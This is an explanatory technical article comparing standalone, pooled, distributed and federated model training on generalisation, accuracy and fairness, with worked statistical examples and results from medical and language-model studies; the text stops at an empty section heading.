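# Standalone, distributed and federated training compared on generalisation, accuracy and fairness

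## The training regimes and the terms of comparison

Several organisations often hold data for the same prediction task. Each can train a model on its own records, all of them can copy their records into one dataset, or they can train a model jointly by exchanging updates to it while the records stay where they are. Researchers compare these regimes to learn how accurate the resulting models are on new data and which participants benefit. A participant is any party with its own training data, such as a hospital, a bank or a phone.

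As an example, suppose five hospitals each have 400 intensive-care records. Each record contains what the staff knew about a patient after one day (age, blood pressure, laboratory values) and whether that patient later needed a ventilator. The hospitals want a model that uses the first-day information to predict whether a patient will need a ventilator.

### Five ways to train

Under *standalone training* each hospital fits a model to its own 400 records. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a loss measures how far its predictions fall from the recorded outcomes. Training usually means gradient descent. The gradient gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The algorithm moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form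 for neural networks, computes the gradient on a small random batch of records at each step. For a parameter $w_j$ and the loss $E_i$ on batch $i$, the update is

$$w_j := w_j - \alpha \frac{\partial E_i}{\partial w_j}$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. One pass through all the records is an epoch. Nothing leaves any hospital, and the five hospitals end up with five different models.

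In *pooled training*, every hospital copies its records to one place, and the same algorithm is then run on all 2,000 records. This produces one model, and whoever runs the central machine decides who gets it.

*Distributed training* splits the work of computing gradients among several workers, each with part of the data and a copy of the model. A parameter server keeps the current parameters. Each worker downloads them, computes a gradient on its part of the data and sends the gradient back. If the workers are our hospitals, they send out gradients but keep their records in-house. The term also covers a company that spreads its data over a thousand of its own machines.

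*Federated training* is distributed training in which the records never leave their owner and each participant usually takes many local steps before sending an update. The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In one communication round, the server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it further on its 400 records, and the server averages the five results, weighting each by its number of records. At the end, all five hospitals hold the same model. The updates can still reveal something about the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues, who introduced FedAvg in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), point out that the gradient of a simple word-count model can reveal exactly which words a phone's user typed.

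The hospitals could also train without a server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes this *serverless* or decentralised arrangement. Each hospital takes a training step on its own data and then averages its parameters with those of the few hospitals it is connected to. Each has its own copy of the model, with no single shared version, and under a suitable procedure the copies gradually converge. Some central authority tends to remain in practice, because somebody still has to choose the model and find the bugs.

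### Where the names come from

Distributed training of neural networks began as a way to train very large models. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) set out to train networks with billions of parameters on tens of thousands of processor cores. Working inside Google, they split the training data into subsets, ran a copy of the model on each, and let the copies communicate through a parameter server. They brought a speech model to the accuracy it reached on a single graphics processor in less than a tenth of the time. Nobody in that setting wants a model trained on only one machine's subset, so standalone accuracy hardly comes up.

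In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), Shokri and Shmatikov applied distributed training to data held by separate owners. They noted that earlier techniques all assumed that a single entity controls the training. In their algorithm, distributed selective stochastic gradient descent (DSSGD), each participant trains on its own data and uploads only a chosen fraction of its parameter changes, for instance the largest. They compared DSSGD with two baselines, which they called "standalone" and "centralized" training. Centralized training pools the participants' data.

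McMahan and colleagues coined "federated learning" a year later, with phones in mind. Phones make for very many participants with slow connections, each holding few examples, in unequal amounts, that reflect one person's habits. Avent and colleagues then widened the term to cover groups of 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks ("cross-silo") alongside fleets of up to ten billion devices ("cross-device"). Their definition requires a coordinating server, so it excludes the serverless arrangement. They also note that in a datacentre any machine can read any part of the data, and the operator can shuffle the examples and distribute them evenly. Five hospitals can't do this, which matters a good deal for accuracy.

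Papers since then have used the terms loosely. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models*, treat federated learning as a special case of distributed learning. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, use the two terms interchangeably and classify both FedAvg and DSSGD as "Distributed". Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Private, Yet Practical, Multiparty Deep Learning*, use another name for joint training by autonomous data owners. Statisticians use "distributed learning" most broadly. Zhou, Gong and Xiang (2023), in *Distributed Computing and Inference for Big Data*, apply it to everything from processors that share one memory to hospitals whose records form "data islands". One of their main criteria for a method is whether its estimate is equivalent to the one obtained from all the data together.

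Standalone training is also called "local" or "isolated" training, and *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), a benchmark for adapting language models, calls it "single-institution" training. However, "standalone" sometimes refers to a single party training on *all* the data, which is pooled training. Readers therefore have to check what "matches standalone accuracy" means, because matching local training is a weak result and matching pooled training is a strong one.

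### Error on new records

A model's training error is its average loss on the records it trained on. Its test error is its average loss on records not used in training. Test error estimates generalisation, which is how well the model performs on new cases from the same source. A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training sample, so that its test error is much higher than its training error.

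Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) report a typical case of overfitting in *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular*. Eight dentists each labelled between 613 and 793 X-ray crops of lower wisdom teeth, marking whether the root overlaps the canal that carries the nerve. The researchers treated each dentist's images as one participant's data and trained a standard image network under the standalone, federated and pooled regimes. Training loss fell quickly and smoothly, but loss on held-out images fluctuated and in many runs rose. This overfitting occurred under all three regimes, even when the network was trained on the pooled set of some 5,400 images.

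How much one participant can learn from another depends on whether their data come from the same distribution. Suppose somebody had shuffled all 2,000 hospital records and dealt them out at random. Each hospital would then hold a small but fair sample of the whole, and its data would be IID (independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues state this in terms of the loss. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ on participant $k$'s $n_k$ records, and $n$ for the total number of records. The loss on the pooled data is

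$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

If examples are assigned to hospitals at random, the expected value of each hospital's loss $F_k(w)$ equals the pooled loss $f(w)$, so $F_k$ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of $f$. Otherwise, the data are non-IID, or heterogeneous, and $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

Real participants are usually heterogeneous. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used data from intensive-care patients in three American health systems. African Americans made up 55% of the patients in one system, but 12% and 7% in the others. Labels can differ as much as patients do. Two of the dentists in the wisdom-tooth study labelled images from the same public collection, and one marked an overlap in 12% of images while the other did so in 41%.

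Heterogeneity also makes the word "overfitting" ambiguous. Shokri and Shmatikov give the example of a clinic whose very homogeneous records produce "an overfitted model" that is inaccurate on other inputs. Two different problems can cause this inaccuracy. A model trained on 400 records may fit chance patterns in them and do badly even on the clinic's own next patient; more records from the same clinic would help with that. A model trained on a million of the clinic's records would hardly overfit, but it could still fail on patients of a kind the clinic never sees, and only records from elsewhere would help with that.

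### Whose data, which participant, how much tuning

Whether joint training beats standalone training depends heavily on the test set. In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise eight activities, such as walking or climbing stairs, from the accelerometer data of 15 people, and tested the models both on each person's own data and on everyone's. Each of the 15 standalone models beat the pooled model on the data of the person it was trained on. On everyone's data, the standalone models got between 30% and 60% of cases right, compared with 81% for the federated model and 89% for the pooled model. The own-data test was lenient, since each person's test data came from the same recordings as the training data.

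The wisdom-tooth study shows a milder version. Rubak and colleagues report their scores as AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random image with an overlap above a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average scores over the eight participants are as follows.

| Regime | AUC on the participant's own held-out images (mean) | AUC on a common test set |
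|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 0.765 | 0.672 (mean of eight models) |
| Federated | 0.800 | 0.757 |
| Pooled | 0.853 | 0.831 |

On the common test set, the federated model significantly outperformed seven of the eight standalone models. On the participants' own images, its advantage shrank by more than half and was not statistically significant, but a test with eight participants and 62 to 79 images each could easily miss a moderate gain. A hospital that will use the model on its own patients needs results on its own held-out data, while a company that wants to sell the model to other hospitals needs results on the common test set.

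An average over participants can also hide large differences between them. On participants' own images, federated training gave a mean gain of 0.035, but one participant gained 0.134 and another lost 0.085. The participant whose score fell had the best standalone model of the eight. That model also slightly outperformed the pooled model on his images (0.868 against 0.852), although pooled training is often called the upper bound.

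Some authors report the best participant's accuracy instead. Lyu, Xu and Wang do this because their method deliberately gives participants different models. With 20 participants on a handwritten-digit task, their best participant reached 90.6% accuracy alone and 96.3% with FedAvg. The participants held very unequal amounts of data, and the one with the most presumably needed the others least, so this improvement probably understates what the smallest participants gained. The worst participant's accuracy would show whether anyone is badly served.

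Tuning also affects the comparison. A regime whose learning rate, number of epochs and safeguards against overfitting are chosen more carefully will look better for reasons unrelated to data access. Burkhart and colleagues trained their standalone models for either one epoch or five epochs with extra regularisation, and the longer training gave better scores. With the longer training, the average AUC on each institution's own held-out patients was 0.810 for standalone models and 0.816 for the pooled one. Unequal training effort could outweigh a difference this small. Burkhart and colleagues trained their federated models for one epoch and sensibly compared them with a pooled model also trained for one.

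The common remedy is to use identical settings in every regime. Rubak and colleagues trained the standalone and pooled models for ten epochs and the federated model for five rounds of two epochs each. *Federated Transformer-GNN for Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Localization with Modality-Level Explainability* (2026) likewise uses the same 15-million-parameter network and training settings for all regimes, although the smallest participant had only 225 scans. This treats the regimes equally, but it may not be fair to the standalone one, since a participant with 225 scans might do better with a smaller network or an earlier stop, and would choose one if it were really on its own.

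Tuning separately for each participant is difficult when a participant has few records, because it also has few records to tune on. *Motley* (2022), a benchmark for adapting a shared model to each participant, tested separate tuning on one dataset. Settings chosen for each participant worked worse than one global choice, even though the global choice suited most participants and hurt others. It is therefore hard to define what tuning each regime equally carefully means, and harder to verify it, so small differences between regimes are suspect.

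### Three senses of fairness

The five hospitals might argue about fairness as well as accuracy, and "fair" in a paper's title may refer to any of three things. *Collaborative fairness* means that participants who contribute more receive better models. A hospital with 4,000 good records may object if one with 40 gets the same model. *Accuracy evenness* means that the shared model is about equally accurate for all participants, whatever they contributed. The *group fairness gap* is the difference between demographic groups of patients, such as men and women, in how often the model gives them a favourable prediction or makes an error about them. A method that improves one of these can worsen another. For example, giving the large hospital a better model deliberately makes accuracy less even.

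## Why a model trained on one small dataset overfits

Imagine that one of the five hospitals could collect its 400 records many times over, each time from new patients of the same population, and fit the same kind of model to every collection. The fitted models would differ, because different patients happened to arrive. Their average might also differ from the best model of that kind. Excess risk is the expected error on new patients minus the error of the best model in the class, and for squared error it splits into exactly these two parts. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, writes the split for a linear model with true coefficients $\beta$, fitted coefficients $\hat\beta$ and standardised, uncorrelated inputs:

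$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2 = \|\beta-\mathbb{E}\hat\beta\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta-\mathbb{E}\hat\beta\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Overfitting on a small dataset is mostly variance, because another sample would have had different chance patterns and produced a noticeably different model. Restricting the model lowers the variance but usually raises the bias.

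### A bound for any distribution

Learning theory can limit the excess risk without any knowledge of the distribution. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, give the standard result for a participant that trains alone. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the participant picks the model with the lowest training error on $n$ samples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk is at most of order

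$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is. For a linear model it is roughly the number of coefficients, and for neural networks it grows with the number of parameters. The bound halves when the amount of data quadruples.

Mansour and colleagues apply this to phone keyboards that predict the next word. A typical user supplies hundreds of samples, while the model's pseudo-dimension is in the millions. With $d$ at one million and $n$ at 400, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 50, which is uninformative as an upper limit because the loss can never exceed 1. Pooling the data of 2,500 such users would only lower it to 1, still too high to be informative. This doesn't prove that a phone's own model would be bad, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution and doesn't account for the training algorithm or the initial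 weights, which both matter a lot in practice.

### An exact case

Linear regression gives sharper numbers. Let the outcome be a weighted sum of $d$ Gaussian inputs plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let a participant fit the weights by ordinary least squares. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) includes a short proof that, for $n > d+1$, the excess risk is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

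To prove this, let $X$ be the table of inputs, with one row per record. Given $X$, the errors in the fitted weights have covariance $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$. If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ over all possible datasets is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$. An error in a weight affects predictions in proportion to how much the inputs vary, so we multiply by $\Sigma$ and take the trace. The $\Sigma$ cancels $\Sigma^{-1}$, which leaves $d$. Least squares has no bias here, so all of the excess risk is variance.

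With 50 input variables and ten participants holding 60 records each from the same distribution, a participant that trains alone has an excess risk of $50\sigma^2/9$, or $5.56\sigma^2$. If all ten pool their data, the excess risk falls to $50\sigma^2/549$, or $0.091\sigma^2$, about sixty times lower. Ten times the data gives much more than a tenfold improvement because each participant has only slightly more records than input variables. If the participants needed predictions only at the data points they trained on, the excess risk would be at most $\sigma^2 d/n$, as *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) notes, and pooling would cut that limit tenfold.

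The factor of sixty also applies only to the excess risk. Outcomes contain noise that no model can predict, so the squared error on new records falls from $6.56\sigma^2$ to $1.09\sigma^2$, about sixfold. Participants with more records gain less. If each of the five hospitals fits a model with 50 inputs to 400 records, pooling lowers its excess risk from $0.143\sigma^2$ to $0.026\sigma^2$, and its squared error on new records by about a tenth.

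### When two participants do worse together

The formula requires more records than coefficients. With 25 records and 50 coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce the training outcomes exactly. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the set with the smallest norm, $\|\hat\beta\|$. Nakkiran shows that its excess risk, when $d$ is large, is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\|\beta\|^2+\sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n}$$

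The first term falls as the number of records $n$ grows, because the model captures more of the signal. The second term comes from noise and grows without limit as $n$ approaches the number of coefficients $d$. Two participants with 25 records each can therefore get a worse model by pooling their data. If the model has 50 coefficients, the error is tolerable with 25 records but at its highest with 50.

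With 50 records, exactly one set of coefficients fits the data perfectly, and it reproduces all the noise as well as the signal. As the number of records approaches 50, each new record lies almost entirely in directions that earlier records already cover. The model can fit the new record's noise only through the small part outside those directions, which requires very large coefficients. With more than 50 records, no set of coefficients fits them all exactly, and the noise starts to average out.

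The table shows the resulting excess risks, in units of $\sigma^2$, for participants with 25 records each. The signal strength is $\|\beta\|^2$, the variance in the outcome that the inputs explain. The "tuned" columns add the best possible regularisation, using the same large-$d$ approximation.

| Participants pooling | Records | Weak signal ($\|\beta\|^2=\sigma^2$), no regularisation | Weak signal, tuned | Strong signal ($\|\beta\|^2=100\sigma^2$), no regularisation | Strong signal, tuned |
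|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 | 50 | infinite | 0.62 | infinite | 9.5 |
| 3 | 75 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The infinite error is an average over possible datasets; any single dataset gives a finite, though usually large, error. When the signal is weak, three participants together still have a higher error than one alone, and pooling becomes worthwhile only with a fourth. When the signal is strong, adding the third participant already reduces the error enormously.

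This pattern, in which the test error peaks and then falls again, is called double descent. It also occurs in classification. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that when a classifier is fitted by unregularised least squares, both its classification error and its squared error often peak near $n=d$. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) places the peak where the training error first reaches zero as the model grows, or where it last equals zero as the dataset grows. A neural network can have two peaks, one where the number of samples equals the number of input dimensions and another where it equals the number of parameters.

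Regularisation removes the peak. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|\hat\beta\|^2$ to the training loss, which keeps the coefficients from becoming very large. Weight decay does much the same for neural networks by shrinking every parameter slightly at each step. In the example above, the best penalty is $\lambda = d\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$, and with it the error never rises as data is added. This is because ridge with this penalty has the lowest error of all estimates that are linear in the outcomes, averaged over the directions in which the true coefficients might point. Those estimates include ones that ignore the newest record, so the best estimate with that record is at least as good as the best one without it.

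Tuning also changes the earlier result for ten participants with 60 records each. With a weak signal, a well-tuned ridge penalty reduces the standalone model's excess risk from $5.56\sigma^2$ to about $0.57\sigma^2$, and the pooled model's to about $0.083\sigma^2$. Pooling then reduces excess risk about sevenfold instead of sixtyfold. With the strong signal, pooling still reduces it by a factor of about 44. A researcher who leaves the standalone baseline unregularised may therefore attribute to collaboration a gain that a simple penalty would have produced.

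Theoretical papers such as *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) have studied this remedy, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues found the same behaviour in language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They trained networks of up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text, repeating the text many times. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many repetitions raised the loss on held-out text, and the largest network did worse than one less than half its size. The best weight decay for the two largest networks was 3.2, about thirty times the usual value. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of repetitions together, every increase in size lowered the loss.

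### Does a perfect fit do harm?

Statisticians have found that, under certain conditions, a model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict new cases almost as well as the best model of its class, which they call benign overfitting. A training error of zero is therefore not proof that a model will predict new cases poorly.

Nakkiran's formula shows part of how overfitting can be benign. With 25 records and 5,000 inputs, the noise term is only $0.005\sigma^2$, because the noise is spread over thousands of coefficients, each too small to disturb a new prediction. However, the first term is then 99.5% of $\|\beta\|^2$, so the model has also learned almost nothing. For overfitting to be benign, the inputs need a few directions that vary strongly and carry the signal, plus many weak directions that can absorb the noise. The inputs in the example are uncorrelated and equally important,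 so they don't have that structure. Whether a given hospital's data have it must be tested empirically.

So the harm comes from how a model fits the noise, and only held-out records can reveal it. A classroom experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) used 80 training photographs, half of cats and half of trucks. A network trained with augmentation, which means random alterations of the training images, fitted all 80 correctly and reached 80.6% on validation images. It did better than a network with weight decay, which fitted only 94.6% of the training photographs and reached 75.9%. The weight decay was too strong for this network, so the result was worse than with no safeguard at all.

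### Too few records or too narrow a population

Lyu and colleagues, in their paper on fair federated models, open with the claim that standalone training "tends to result in overfitting and low utility", and they blame the homogeneity of one party's data. This runs together the two faults that the clinic example separated. Write $\hat h$ for the model the clinic fits, $h_1$ for the best model for the clinic's own population, and $h_T$ for the best model for the population on which somebody will use it. If $L_T$ is the expected loss on that target population, then

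$$L_T(\hat h)-L_T(h_T)=\big[L_T(\hat h)-L_T(h_1)\big]+\big[L_T(h_1)-L_T(h_T)\big]$$

The first bracket is the added error from having few records. The second is the added error from training on a narrow population, which disappears if the clinic uses the model only on its own patients.

In the study of three American health systems by Burkhart and colleagues, each system had between about 15,000 and 46,000 training patients, so none was short of records. Even so, models built with a standard decision-tree method scored an average AUC of 0.793 at the institution that trained them and 0.715 at the others. Most of this drop must come from differences between populations and recording habits.

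Burkhart and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next event in a patient's record, then used the networks' internal representations as input to simple classifiers. Performance fell by only 0.025 on average when these models were moved to another institution, although each network had been trained on records from just one. A richer training task may therefore help a model generalise from a narrow dataset. The comparison could overstate the networks' advantage, though, because Burkhart and colleagues seem to have fitted the final classifiers on the receiving institution's records.

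The experiment reduced the number of local records to study the effect of scarce data. At the smallest sizes, a federated model trained at the other two institutions generally outperformed the local one, even though its training data included no local patients. Local models became competitive after roughly 3,000 examples, though this number varied by institution and measure. All of these networks started from random weights.

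The number of records can also overstate how much data a participant has. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (Tupper and Gagné, 2025) used tissue images from five hospitals. Each hospital contributed many small image patches, but they came from only seven to ten patients. Patches from one patient resemble each other, so a thousand more of them add little. Such a hospital has data from too few patients, and therefore from a narrow population.

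Regularisation reduces variance but adds no information about patients the hospital never sees. Augmentation can help a little with those missing patients when somebody knows in advance how other populations differ and can imitate the difference, for instance by varying the colours of a tissue stain. Pretrained weights can help with both problems if the pretraining data covered the missing kinds of cases, but they may also carry over misleading cues. *FedHisto-PAST* (2026), on lung tissue images, notes that freezing pretrained features may stabilise training on small data but cannot by itself remove shortcuts specific to an institution. It cites evidence that features from large pathology models encode which site an image came from, and that this hurts accuracy at new sites.

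### How far regularisation and augmentation go

Kim and colleagues measured the largest benefit by tuning weight decay and averaging the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. Averaging removes the part of the variance due to the random start and the order of the data. Three networks of 300 million parameters together did better than their estimate for a single, infinitely large regularised network. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination. For a lone participant, that would be like four others joining with the same amount and kind of data. The figure assumes unlimited computing power and comes from training on 200 million tokens of web text, so it may not hold for a dataset of 400 patient records.

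Strong weight decay can also do harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits a formula to the loss of language models that repeat their training data. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the formula's overfitting coefficient by about 70%, but it raised the loss of models that saw each text only once. Weight decay was also too strong in the classroom experiment, even at a fifth of the value that had suited a much smaller network. A participant therefore has to find the right strength on held-out records. Augmentation gained at most five percentage points in that experiment, since the result without safeguards was between 75.9% and 80.6%.

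There is also direct evidence that regularisation can't replace extra data, even when that data is degraded. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) trained two types of network on a tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using twelve strengths of weight decay. No setting matched the best result from adding low-resolution images to the same tenth.

### Starting from pretrained weights

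Most participants in 2026 would adapt a network that somebody else trained on a large public dataset, which is called fine-tuning, rather than start from random weights. A common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but a correction of rank 16 has only 32,000. This reduces how much the model can change in response to a small sample. The keyboard calculation, which compares millions of parameters with hundreds of samples, therefore overstates the risk of overfitting for a participant that fine-tunes.

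The benefit of the starting weights depends on what they were trained for. *Scaling Synthetic-Image Pre-Training for Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Vision Models* (2026) cites an earlier result on chest X-rays. Weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, improved accuracy by only 0.2% over random weights, while weights trained on synthetic images relevant to the task improved it by 5.9%.

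For tables of numbers, such as the hospitals' first-day measurements, the best-known pretrained model is TabPFN. Its developers say it beats all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 samples. *TabPFN* (2025), an assessment for statisticians, interprets the model as approximate Bayesian inference, with pretraining acting as a prior, much like a ridge penalty. It also found that TabPFN, without any adjustment, sometimes outperformed specialised methods. A newer version, TabPFN 3, accepts up to a million rows, according to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026). A hospital with 400 records should probably try such a model before negotiating joint training with four others.

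In *Pub2FedIE*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of pretraining against federation. They adapted two language models to find medical problems, tests, drugs and treatments in clinical notes, treating each of three sources of notes as a simulated participant. Some runs started from a fresh LoRA adapter (the set of small corrections), and others from one already trained on six public biomedical datasets. Scores are F1, from 0 to 100, which combines the share of extractions that are correct with the share of items found. They tested each local model on notes from its own source.

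After 30 training steps, or at most 240 examples per participant, the public preparation raised the local models' F1 by 13.2 points for one language model and 13.8 for the other. Averaging the three prepared adapters into a federated one added 3.6 and 4.1 points. Cao and colleagues also report that the prepared federated model beat the unprepared one by 14.8 and 18.7 points. Subtracting the gain from averaging puts a participant that trained alone from the public adapter about 11 and 15 points ahead of the unprepared federated model. After 120 steps, averaging changed the prepared models' scores by only +0.2 and −0.7. The experiment limited training steps, not the data each participant owned, so it may understate what federation offers a participant that has already trained on all its records. The effect of federation also varied by source, which the average scores don't show. With one language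 model at 60 steps, federation raised the score on one source by 11 points and lowered it on another by 1.5.

Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis*, trained on X-rays from one children's and four adult datasets. The children's dataset had 7,728 training images, and the average AUC on it was 0.767 for the local model, 0.774 for plain federation and 0.786 for federation with weights pretrained on non-medical images. Only the last differed significantly from local training. Because that model differed from the local one in both starting weights and training regime, the two effects are harder to separate, but the weights account for the larger part of the gain. A local model with the same pretrained weights might have done nearly as well.

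Tupper and Gagné did start every regime from the same small image network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned it with augmentation and a tuned learning rate throughout. Their two tasks were classifying skin lesions and detecting tumours in the tissue patches mentioned above. The skin images came from four clinics but made up six participants, because the benchmark divides one clinic's images by imaging machine. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* applied the same comparison to language models, with five simulated institutions answering medical exam questions or judging the sentiment of financial texts. The table shows mean scores. The image scores are balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, on each participant's own test images. The language scores are plain accuracy on a common test set.

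| Task and method | Local | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, LoRA | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.697 |
| Tumour patches, LoRA | 0.844 | 0.882 | 0.905 |
| Medical exams (MedQA), LoRA | 0.659 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Medical exams (MedMCQA), LoRA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.763 |
| Financial sentiment (FiQA-SA), LoRA | 0.655 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Financial sentiment (FiQA-SA), IA3 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.863 |

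On skin lesions, federated training made no difference on average, but one participant scored only 0.356 training alone, compared with 0.685 with federated training and 0.787 with pooled data. Pretrained weights and augmentation evidently weren't enough for that participant when it trained alone. Another participant did best training alone.

Scarcity of data can hardly explain the much larger gaps in the language tasks. On MedMCQA, the gap was 15 points even though each institution held thousands of questions and the model had already specialised in medicine. The more likely cause is how the benchmark divided the data, which gave institutions different proportions of questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. A model trained on questions whose answer is often B can learn to favour B, which lowers its score on the common test set. This is an artificial version of the problem of training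 on a narrow population, since real hospitals' data isn't skewed towards one answer letter. Sherpa.ai, which published the benchmark, was testing its own federated platform and ran each setting with a single random seed.

The last two rows use the same language model, Qwen3-4B, and the same data, and differ only in the fine-tuning method. IA3 rescales some of the network's internal signals and trains far fewer parameters than LoRA. Switching from LoRA to IA3 raised the local score by 20 points, nearly closing the gap with the federated model, and lowered the federated and pooled scores by under four points. Local models also scored higher with IA3 than with LoRA for four of the other six language models on this task. For the larger Qwen3-8B, however, the local score dropped from 0.650 with LoRA to 0.416 with IA3, so an institution training alone would have to try both methods on held-out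 data.

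## When pooling lowers a participant's error and when it raises it

Training on other participants' records lowers the variance of a model. If those records come from different distributions, they also bias the model away from what fits each participant best. Pooling lowers a participant's error only if the first effect is larger than the second. Estimating an average is the simplest task that shows both effects.

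Suppose each hospital wants to estimate the average number of days its ventilated patients spend on the ventilator. Hospital $j$ has a true average $\theta_j$ and $n_j$ records. Individual patients' days vary around the hospital's average with variance $m$, and the true averages vary between hospitals with variance $v$. Each hospital wants a small squared error for its own $\theta_j$, not for the average over all hospitals. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out the exact expected error in this model.

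A hospital that works alone uses the mean of its own records, which has error $m/n_j$. In a federation with $N$ records in total, every hospital uses the average of the local means, weighted by number of records. This equals the mean of the pooled data, so federated and pooled training coincide here. The error of the shared estimate $\hat\theta$ for hospital $j$ has two parts:

$$\hat\theta-\theta_j=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\big(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i\big)+\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{n_i}{N}\theta_i-\frac{N-n_j}{N}\theta_j\Big)$$

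The first sum is sampling noise. Each term has variance $(n_i/N)^2\cdot m/n_i$, and together they add up to $m/N$. In the bracket, the weights on the true averages sum to zero, so whatever the hospitals have in common cancels. What remains is $v$ times the sum of the squared weights. The expected squared error is therefore

$$\frac{m}{N}+v\,\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}n_i^2+(N-n_j)^2}{N^2}$$

Donahue and Kleinberg use $m=10$ and $v=1$ as their example. For the hospitals, stays would then vary by about three days around the local average, and local averages by about one day. The table gives the errors of three participants, a, b and c, for different amounts of data.

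| Records of a, b, c | All alone | a and b together, c alone | a alone, b and c together | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 2, 1.72, 0.39 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |

Pooling cuts every participant's error by a third when each has 5 records but doubles it when each has 25, even though the participants differ from each other no more in the second case.

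### The threshold for participants of equal size

If $K$ participants hold $n$ records each, the formula simplifies to

$$v+\frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{m}{n}-v\Big)$$

With $K=1$ this is $m/n$, the error of working alone. As $K$ grows, the error moves steadily towards $v$, the error of using the exact average over all participants as the estimate for one of them. Each additional partner therefore lowers the error if $m/n$ is larger than $v$ and raises it if $m/n$ is smaller. The threshold is $n=m/v$, or 10 records in the example, and it doesn't depend on the number of participants.

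These errors are averages over the values that the true means might take, so an individual participant can fare differently. When the three participants have 5 records each, one whose true mean lies a distance $\delta$ from the average of the population of participants has an expected error of $0.89+0.44\,\delta^2$ in the federation. This exceeds 2, the error of working alone, once $\delta$ is above 1.58. If the true means follow a normal distribution, about one participant in nine is that far from the average and does worse by joining. With 25 records each, about one in four is close enough to the average to gain, even though pooling doubles the error averaged over the possible true means. In this model no participant knows its own $\delta$ beforehand.

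The same algebra covers linear regression if the participants average their fitted coefficients. The excess risk of least squares replaces $m/n$, and $v$ becomes the variance between the participants' true predictions. In the previous section, a hospital with 400 records and 50 inputs had an excess risk of $0.143\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of the outcomes. Averaging the models of five such hospitals lowers their expected error if the variance between their true predictions is less than about a seventh of the noise variance.

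In regression, however, averaging fitted models differs from fitting one model to pooled data. For the ten participants with 60 records and 50 inputs each, averaging would lower the excess risk from $5.56\sigma^2$ to $0.556\sigma^2$, whereas pooling lowered it to $0.091\sigma^2$. For the rest of their analysis, Donahue and Kleinberg avoid this complication by assuming many more records than inputs.

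### Which participants stay together

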